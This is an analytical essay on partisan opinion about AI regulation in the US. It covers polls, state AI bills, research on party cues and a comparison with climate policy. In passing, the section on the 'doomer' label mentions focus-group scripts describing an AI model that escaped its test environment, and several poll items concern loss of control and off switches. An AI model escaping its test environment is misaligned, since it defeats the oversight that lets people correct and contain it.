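### Trust in whoever regulates

Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) to show the share of each party with little or no confidence in two institutions. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024, and Trump was president by the February 2026 survey.

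| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were the more distrustful party by 16 points in 2024, and Democrats were by 13 points in 2026, a swing of 29 points in about two years. The change of president is the obvious explanation. Anderson and Bishop reported that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats already trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The survey question was about "the U.S." rather than its government, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the table's, but they place the reversal early in Trump's term.

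Democrats who distrust the government on AI still favor regulation. In the March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans. People's answers to these questions seem to depend partly on who would be in charge.

A federal agency with power over frontier models would answer, at least in part, to the president, so whichever party is out of power may distrust it. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33% and AI companies with 21%. Audits by independent experts might therefore keep the public's trust through a change of president better than an agency would, though Navigator didn't test that directly.

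Annenberg asked respondents whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. AI regulation also had the most "about the same" answers, at 22% in each party, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

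Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking". The gap is much smaller than on immigration, but at 65 points it is still very large, nearly three times the 24-point gap that the same survey found on whether there was too little regulation. Many people who agree that AI needs more rules disagree sharply about which politician should write them.

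When pollsters ask about parties instead of named politicians, the answers are much less settled. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, few people thought either party had an advantage. So neither party had a secure lead on AI before the midterms, whatever advantage Democrats had on data centers.

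### Liking for AI companies

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. The partisan gap also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X, according to Axios. These gaps are in points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared with the percentage-point gaps in other polls. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, said that technology companies had leaned left in the ranking for a decade and that almost all the AI firms had now shifted to the right.

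Pew's figures, which were gathered with a different method, support this. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to doubt that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, the share of Democrats who doubted it was 12 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans.

The shift is easy to exaggerate. In the Harris survey, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not so far below the 44% of Republicans who said so, although the Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Republicans are not fond of the industry either. In the California survey, 71% of people did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they develop data centers, and most Republicans shared the distrust.

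Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If voters simply followed the president's view of each company, Republicans should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. Perhaps most of them had no view of Anthropic, since only 6% of adults in Pew's February survey used its chatbot Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. The ranking first included Anthropic in 2026, so it can't show whether the dispute changed opinions of the company.

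### Agreement on specific proposals

Partisan gaps are smallest when pollsters describe a particular measure and ask whether people favor it. Two organizations have done this most thoroughly. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, surveyed 2,509 adults nationwide in February and reported the results in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research firm that wants stronger oversight of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) published the results by party.

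| Proposal | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | Maryland | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Government test for new AI that makes critical decisions about people | Maryland | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | Maryland | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| International treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Maryland | 82% | 78% | 4 |
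| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human command | Maryland | 82% | 81% | 1 |
| Labels on publicly distributed deepfakes | Maryland | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Guaranteed "off switch" | AIPI | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Action by Congress on loss of control over AI | AIPI | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| No building of AI until people can control it | AIPI | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI | 72% | 72% | 0 |

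The Maryland group then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in May and June. Majorities of both parties supported every proposal in every state and district. Support for the new agency ranged from 66% to 85% among Republicans and from 76% to 89% among Democrats. Some of that variation must be chance, because the smallest district samples had about 400 people, and only some of them belonged to each party.

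The two organizations had different reasons for asking. The Maryland program worked with a civic center at its own university and with Voice of the People, a nonpartisan group that wants citizens to have more say in government. The program's release names no outside funder, and the partners say they do not advocate policy positions. AIPI runs its own polls. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI, to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. AIPI also has a sister organization that campaigns for AI legislation, so it benefits when its polls show high support for oversight.

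The design of the questions is a bigger problem than sponsorship, and it biases even the neutral university survey. The Maryland researchers chose policies for their series because earlier surveys had found majorities of both parties in favor. Their results show that the parties agree on these proposals, but not that such agreement is typical of AI policy. The program also briefs people on each proposal and has them deliberate before they answer, so its surveys estimate what voters would think after a calm explanation, which few get during a campaign. Both organizations also recruited from online panels instead of drawing people at random.

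AIPI's wording also makes agreement easy. In its January and February polls of battleground districts and states, 81% of voters preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation, which only 6% to 8% wanted. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and the choice doesn't specify what they would cost or who would enforce them. Compulsory testing before release is more concrete, and it was the least popular of the institute's proposals in the table. But 72% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it, so a more concrete proposal does not always produce a larger partisan gap.

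A partisan gap can appear when a question offers an alternative that appeals to one party. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, about six in ten Democrats chose coordination and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. The gap was roughly 20 points, compared with 4 points on the treaty in the Maryland survey. Republicans who supported the treaty could still have been sincere, because a person can favor a treaty after reading about it and still choose national independence when asked to pick between them. Opponents of a real treaty would make sure voters heard about the alternative.

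### Whether the division has begun

Some of the parties' voters already explain AI's effects differently. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help and harm, including whether it would benefit consumers and whether it would replace workers' skills or complement them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers without defining the groups in advance. The version published in Public Opinion Quarterly identifies four types of belief, according to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

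A significant share of the public believed AI would harm consumers and replace workers. People with this view preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines, and they conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

This survey is the best evidence that voters are dividing before most of them have heard much from their parties about AI, but it is narrower than the word "backlash" suggests. It asked about winners and losers in the economy, so it can't show that voters divide in the same way over tests for dangerous capabilities. Because it was taken at a single point in time, it also can't show whether party loyalty shapes beliefs about AI or whether something else, such as people's jobs, shapes both. How voters group on AI can be statistically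 linked to party even while most people in both parties still want more regulation.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. On most questions, Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but they differed on policy. Support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16.

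Support rose overall, from 56% to 74%. The evidence that attention to AI is bringing the parties together is weaker, because the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression, and the two waves questioned different officials.

The gap between the parties varied widely by policy. After controlling for other characteristics, Republicans were about 1.7 points below Democrats on a five-point scale of support for a universal basic income as a response to AI, and about 1.3 points below on higher corporate taxes. They were only about 0.6 points below on rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Party made no significant difference to support for stricter data privacy, the most popular policy. Taxes and welfare, unlike AI safety, divided the parties long before AI became an issue.

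Whether AI looks like a bipartisan issue or a divided one depends on whether one looks at the level of support in each party or the gap between them. Support of 68% in one party and 86% in the other is a majority in both, with an 18-point gap. The level probably matters more to a Republican legislator voting on a safety bill, because most Republican voters would support stricter rules. A party leader looking for an issue on which to attack the other side would find the gaps in trust more useful.

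Voters have so far divided more over who should be in charge of AI than over whether it needs rules. When pollsters repeated the same questions about trust in the government and opinions of companies, they found that the parties had switched positions or moved apart. No comparable series shows the gap on regulation widening, so the evidence of growing division there is much weaker.

Republican voters have only partly adopted Trump's view of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned release, reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on September 15 and 16. In the poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Among the Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure what they thought of it.

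## How a new policy issue becomes partisan

A new issue usually becomes partisan in stages. At first neither party has a position, and legislators from both can work on it together. Then a bill revives an older quarrel, for example over race or the size of government, and the legislators divide. Party leaders take sides in public, and many of their supporters adopt their leaders' views. Members who would still prefer a compromise could then lose their seats for agreeing to one.

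AI policy has gone through these stages somewhat out of order. State legislators were already splitting over AI and racial bias in 2021, before most voters had heard a party leader say much about AI.

### Legislators before the parties had positions

In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Sixty-five percent thought it was better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, and 73% regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern. On the survey question closest to AI safety policy, 45% would have supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. The parties did not differ significantly on whether to start regulating or on risk assessments, and they were only six points apart on the social and ethical risks.

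Democrats and Republicans agreed less on how to regulate. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives. Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more expertise in AI.

Legislators' views of particular uses of AI followed older party lines. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, and 65% and 29% thought the same of autonomous weapons. The parties were within five points of each other on self-driving cars and social media recommendations, which they had no history of fighting over.

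Only about 2% of the legislators responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans were overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators. The small sample especially weakens the findings of agreement. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap has to reach roughly 18 points to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the parties on risk assessments. The gaps on policing and weapons are large enough to be convincing.

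### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can set off partisan conflict:

- the problem definition, meaning what the bill's supporters say is wrong;
- the policy tool, such as a duty to notify people, report data or pass a test;
- the participants, meaning the companies, experts and advocacy groups that argue for or against the bill;
- the existing policy field in which legislators place the bill, such as criminal justice or insurance.

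Political scientists call such a field a policy subsystem. It has its own lobbyists, customary remedies and old disputes, and a new bill can inherit all of them. Sponsors of AI bills could often choose between fields. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing one where the parties fight less. In venue shopping, by contrast, advocates choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature. A sponsor can shop for a subsystem within the same committee by changing what the bill is about.

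All four triggers came up in Idaho in 2019, when state representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the risk assessment algorithms that courts use to help decide which defendants to release before trial.

Supporters first defined the problem as racial bias. In committee, one opponent denied that the bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defense attorneys said that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the danger from algorithms was theoretical by comparison. Chaney and his allies then changed their argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight an algorithm gave each factor.

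The policy tool changed along with the problem. The original bill required proof that an algorithm was free of bias, which legislators doubted anyone could provide. The amended bill dropped that requirement and opened the documents behind the algorithms to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, helped draft the bill and testified for it. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which risk assessments make easier. Republican legislators therefore heard an established industry ask for regulation, when they would normally hear one object to it.

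Finally, supporters shifted the debate over the bill away from criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The story turned the discussion to the government's use of technology on citizens, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill had barely passed its committee, but the legislature approved it unanimously.

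The law that won this consensus no longer required anyone to check for the bias that had prompted it. The case also can't show which trigger mattered most, because supporters changed the problem, the tool and the field at about the same time. And Republicans dominated the Idaho legislature, so the vote is better evidence of agreement among Republicans than of cooperation between evenly matched parties.

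The other laws in the study give some basis for comparison.

| Law | Main requirement | Focus of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their interview videos, and get consent | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed |
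| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their own algorithms and report the results | Discrimination | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools must pause new purchases of facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | Support from both parties |

The two Colorado laws are the most informative pair, because the same state passed them a year apart. In the insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. In the facial recognition debate, six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The facial recognition law was stricter, yet more Republicans voted for it. A strict law therefore doesn't guarantee a party-line vote, which is relevant to AI safety rules such as compulsory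 audits.

Jacobson and colleagues find that bipartisanship eroded in Illinois when legislators went from requiring employers to notify applicants about AI in hiring to requiring data on race. They suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept the notice requirement because it was a light burden and implied that hiring with AI was acceptable, while Democrats could treat it as a first step. One Democrat, Representative Flowers, worried that notice alone would help employers justify using the systems. Such agreement lasts only until somebody proposes the next step. AI safety policy has similar steps, from published safety frameworks to audits to a government power to block releases, so early votes for the mildest step may not predict votes for the others.

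They expect two other changes to make cooperation harder. AI developers were poorly organized in the early debates but have since learned to coordinate their lobbying, and industries that once asked for protection from AI may adapt to it or disappear. The cases end in 2022, too early to test these expectations. They include only bills that became law, so they can't show how often partisan conflict stops a bill from passing, and none of those bills regulated frontier models.

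### Whether voters follow their leaders

A split among legislators reaches voters mainly through party cues. In the classic demonstration, *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare program. When he named no party, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the program, they sided with their own party, even if that meant conservatives supporting generous benefits. The students still believed they had judged the program on its merits.

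Gabriel Lenz looked for the same behavior in real campaigns in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). He used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, to find out whether voters' opinions or their loyalties came first. When an issue became prominent, Lenz found little evidence that voters moved to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they learned the position of the candidate they already preferred and adopted it. If voters treat AI the same way, more attention to safety will lead them to adopt their own party's position, and won't reward the party with the more popular policy.

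In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus studied how party cues affect people's response to arguments. Participants read strong or weak arguments about oil and gas drilling or an immigration bill, along with the parties' positions. Those told that the parties were fairly close together tended to follow the stronger argument, even against their own party. Those told that the parties were far apart followed their party, even when the other side had the stronger argument, and felt more confident in their opinions. Telling voters that the parties are bitterly divided over AI may therefore weaken the effect of the best arguments for safety rules, whether or not the parties are divided.

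Later research suggests that party cues have less influence under some conditions. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) found that cues influence people less when they can easily classify a policy as liberal or conservative. In AI safety, voters can easily classify "more regulation", but they may have no idea whether an incident-reporting rule is liberal or conservative, which would give them more reason to rely on a cue. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested cues as they appear in news coverage, which usually has more detail about the policy than an experimenter's short text, and found that most people barely changed their views. One news story may still be a poor guide to the effect of hearing the same cue for a year.

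No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attached party endorsements to an AI safety rule, such as compulsory testing or audits. The closest experiment is about who should own AI companies. In June 2026, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. The pollsters randomly chose which respondents to tell that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. Naming him reduced Republican support from 59% to 48%, and overall support from 69% to 64%.

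An 11-point drop is large for one name, but the estimate is imprecise. If about a third of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on the drop is around eight points. The parties were also divided over the version that didn't mention Sanders, which 82% of Democrats supported. The result fits Ma and Miles (2025), who ran two experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. But a stock transfer concerns wealth, which the parties have argued about for generations. The effect could well be smaller for a safety test, or larger because people have fewer opinions of their own about safety tests.

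Other recent experiments do not fill this gap. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party, but asked people to judge the candidate, not the policy. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* was due to run from August to November 2026. Its participants reflect on one of their identities, such as their economic identity, before dividing $100 among four organizations, so it does not test party cues either. An experiment on AI safety would be simple to run. Researchers would describe the same audit requirement to everyone, then tell some people that Trump supports it, others that Democratic leaders support it, and the rest nothing about who supports it.

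### The labels on AI safety

Voters may learn what opponents call a bill without ever learning what is in it. Four labels are now common in arguments over AI rules, and each corresponds to at least one of the triggers.

Calling an AI safety test "woke" changes the problem it appears to address. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which told agencies to buy only models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. One safety test might check whether a model helps people make a pathogen, while another checks whether it treats racial groups alike. If opponents call both tests woke, a rule about pathogens becomes part of the same dispute over race that produced partisan votes in Illinois and Colorado. Vice President JD Vance gave a related cue at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, when he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not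 AI safety.

Some voters may already link AI safety with reducing bias. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, covered four forms of AI moderation, including measures for safety and for reducing bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other people to favor all four. The researchers think party leaders helped shape these views, but the survey shows only a correlation. People who already cared about both safety and bias may have chosen those parties.

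An accusation of bias can affect how people respond to an AI system. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. The experiment measured trust in a chatbot but did not measure support for regulating chatbots.

"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It invites listeners to judge the person giving the warning before they consider the evidence. In the Engagious focus groups, the script that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the model that escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. A speaker who follows that order is probably harder to dismiss as a doomer. But no published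 experiment seems to have tested the word, so its effect on either party is a guess.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture," in which a regulator or a rule serves the companies it is supposed to control. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought the companies were genuinely trying to protect the public. Despite this distrust of companies' motives, 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans in the same survey wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models.

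*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had influenced its position. Critics of preemption and other industry-friendly measures make much the same accusation when they speak of a "Big Tech giveaway", and that label could have a similar effect. A Republican who hears that donors wrote Trump's AI policy may be less inclined to adopt it, which would narrow the division between the parties. In a poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, 54% of about 1,800 people said the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech, and 26% disagreed. However, the group had an interest in that answer, and its poll offered a choice between two rather loaded statements.

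### Divisions inside each party

A party's supporters can follow their leaders' cue only if the leaders agree, and on AI they often don't. In the newsletter *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Saunders sorts prominent figures in each party into opponents and supporters of AI. Among Republicans, Saunders lists Senator Josh Hawley and the commentator Steve Bannon as opponents, and Sacks, Vance and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel as supporters. Among Democrats, Saunders lists Sanders, Senator Elizabeth Warren and the former antitrust official Lina Khan as opponents, and a smaller group of supporters that includes the investor Reid Hoffman and California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

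Critics in both parties attack concentrated corporate power in similar terms, but Saunders notes that they want different remedies. As head of the Federal Trade Commission, Khan challenged mergers, while Hawley has worked on the legal immunity of online platforms and a ban on TikTok. Sanders is mainly concerned about job losses. Together, these critics could block an industry bill more easily than they could write their own.

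The categories also don't fit AI safety policy well. Saunders counts Newsom and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, among the pro-AI Democrats. Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill but signed another, and Bores sponsored New York's law on frontier models. A politician can welcome the technology and still want outsiders to test it, so a party that becomes "pro-AI" won't necessarily oppose safety rules.

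Republican disagreements have reached the states. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's effort to override state AI laws and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights", according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that having no regulation was best. Toscano and Stone's survey of all voters, not just Republicans, suggests that the populists' message is more popular. They showed respondents unattributed quotations, and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. 35% agreed with Sacks that the government should cut red tape to help American companies win, and 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation.

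Trump has not always sided with the investors. In June 2026, he was considering public stakes in AI companies while Sacks, who had by then left the White House, called Sanders's stock proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Semafor's *Debatable* called Trump and Sanders an "unusual duo" for their shared interest in the idea. If Verasight's pollsters had attached Trump's name to a similar proposal, Republican support might have risen.

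Political scientists disagree about what happens when party leaders settle on a position. In one account of how American parties realigned over race after 1964, leaders moved first and voters followed. Saunders argues that voters did at least as much of the sorting themselves, by moving to the party that matched their existing views once its leaders made the choice clear. If voters follow leaders, whichever Republican faction controls the White House can set the party's view of AI safety, but if voters sort themselves, some Republicans who want strict rules may reject that view or eventually leave the party. In September 2026, Trump's AI policy was far less popular among Republicans than Trump was, which is some evidence that voters don't simply follow their leaders, although they can take years to do so.

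### When compromise becomes costly

Compromise can hurt a legislator politically well before voters have divided along party lines, because party leaders and activists notice it before voters do. In Utah, the Trump administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill, Politico reported. Pressure from within their own party was enough to make the legislators choose between their bill and their president.

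Democratic legislators face pressure from their own side. In December 2025, pollsters working for the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) described preemption as "Republicans' policy" and asked whether Democratic leaders should work hard to block it and whether voters would support challengers in Democratic primaries. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, accuses the pollster Blue Rose Research of looking for AI rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF has its own reasons to object, but strategists in both parties have little use for an issue on which the parties agree.

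This matters for AI safety because in the most obvious federal bargain, Congress would preempt state AI laws, as the industry wants, and in return set national safety requirements for frontier models. A Democrat might think this is a good trade. But once preemption is known as "Republicans' policy", a primary challenger can attack the Democrat for voting for it without mentioning the safety requirements.

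## What the history of climate policy shows

American environmental policy has gone from broad agreement between the parties to almost complete division. In 1990, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to reduce acid rain. In 2022, Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans rolled it back. People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics often treat this history as a warning, but researchers disagree about why the parties split.

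### From agreement to division

Republican presidents helped build American environmental law. Richard Nixon signed the Endangered Species Act and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In June 1989, George H. W. Bush proposed amending the Clean Air Act to deal with acid rain, toxic air pollution and smog. A Democratic committee chairman, John Dingell, introduced Bush's bill in the House with 146 cosponsors, according to the EPA. The House passed its version 401 to 21, and the Senate passed its own 89 to 11.

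Thirty-nine of 45 Republican senators and 50 of 55 Democrats voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*. The five Democrats who voted no all represented West Virginia, Illinois or Ohio, states that produced the high-sulfur coal that acid rain rules would make harder to sell. They evidently put the local economy ahead of party.

The parties were already further apart on other environmental votes. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Its *LCV Scorecard 1990* (1990) gave Republican senators an average of 32 and Democratic senators 65. The table adds averages for other years from IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health* (1970), Dykstra's (2021) *Keeping score on the environment* (1980), Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever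 on Environmental Issues, Group Says* (2016) and Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* (2017).

| Year | Chamber | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Senate | 29 | 44 | 15 |
| 1980 | House | 37 | 54 | 17 |
| 1990 | Senate | 32 | 65 | 33 |
| 1990 | House | 40 | 68 | 28 |
| 2016 | House | 5 | 94 | 89 |
| 2017 | Senate | 1 | 93 | 92 |

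The League of Conservation Voters' scores somewhat overstate the division between the parties, because the group normally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees (*2025 Scorecard Report*). Even so, the division has clearly grown. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) found that most members of Congress had mixed records in 1969–1970, but by 2015–2016 most scored close to 0 or 100. The change was gradual and followed the same pattern in both chambers.

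Voters divided over global warming mostly after 1997. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending, but that gap had closed by the end of the 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. When Gallup asked in 1997 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats said yes. By 2008 the shares were 42% and 76%, a gap of 34 points, according to *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016). In March 2026 they were 28% and 82%, a gap of 54 points, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

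The parties are just as far apart on what government should do. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change. In 2026 polls on whether government does too little to regulate AI, the parties differed by 18 to 24 points.

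In 1990, the two parties in Congress were already around 30 points apart in their votes, while their voters hardly differed. Votes on bills and survey answers are not measured on the same scale, but Congress divided before voters did, which is discouraging for anyone who expects today's agreement among voters to keep legislators from dividing over AI.

### Why the parties divided

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a report for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger blames the choices of particular people for environmentalism becoming partisan. According to the summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, environmentalists and climate scientists sought allies among Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Badly designed proposals then gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans.

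Two of those proposals came from the Clinton administration. Its 1993 energy tax would have taxed energy rather than carbon, so it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, and the administration kept adding exemptions to win votes. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of rich countries but not developing ones, months after the Senate had unanimously opposed any such treaty.

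Heninger's best evidence comes from other countries. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant gap between left and right on climate, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. South Korea and France have fierce party politics but little party division over the environment. Division was therefore not inevitable everywhere, but something about the United States other than the movement's choices could explain why it differs from these countries.

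*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* accepts that the division happened but objects that Heninger never shows that the movement's choices caused it. Heninger doesn't say what environmentalists should have done instead, or why it would have worked. The reviewer's rival explanation is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that the conflict became acute in the 1990s because climate proposals first threatened the companies' profits then.

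Karol's dates are also evidence against a turning point in the early 1990s. The League of Conservation Voters endorsed the Democrat Jimmy Carter for president in 1980 because it feared Ronald Reagan, and another large environmental group, the Sierra Club, backed the Democratic candidate in 1984. By then, party was already becoming a better predictor of votes in Congress. Heninger's account fits public opinion better, since Republican voters remained sympathetic throughout the 1980s.

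Dunlap and colleagues put more weight on organized opposition. They describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks, sympathetic media and a few contrarian scientists. In 2009, groups with wealthy conservative donors directed the anger of the Tea Party, a movement against President Barack Obama, at a climate bill. Campaign donations also fit this explanation. Oil and gas producers gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans in 1990, when commercial banks still gave slightly more to Democrats. Oil and gas producers then moved much further toward Republicans. But Karol cautions that donors may be rewarding politicians who already agree with them rather than persuading them.

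Voters in coal and oil regions also had their own reasons to oppose climate policy. Egan and Mullin (2023) argue in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republican resistance serves a base of voters whose jobs and towns depend on carbon-intensive industries. That base is fairly new. In 1971–1972, energy and mining jobs made up a slightly larger share of employment in Democrats' constituencies than in Republicans'. By 2015–2016, the share in Republicans' constituencies was three times that in Democrats', though still only 0.74%.

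Karol tested how much local interests matter by looking at states with one senator from each party, since both represent the same people. If local interests drove the division, those pairs should have stayed closer together than the Senate as a whole, but they grew apart by about as much. The two senators presumably answered to different supporters, donors and activists, so interests may still have mattered, but the location of the jobs can't explain most of the change.

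Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters were reacting against the messengers. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that climate skepticism moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also tested party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans. In *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, they say there is "relatively little evidence" that the industry's misinformation campaign influenced the public directly. But news coverage may not be the main influence on climate opinion. A working paper by Magnus finds that social pressure shapes it much more than the media do.

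The years after Obama's election show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who thought global warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%. Republicans were hearing about warming from a Democratic president who was promoting a climate bill. But industry and conservative groups were also campaigning against the bill, during a severe recession. Belief fell among Democrats too, from 76% to 70%, which a reaction against Democratic messengers can't explain.

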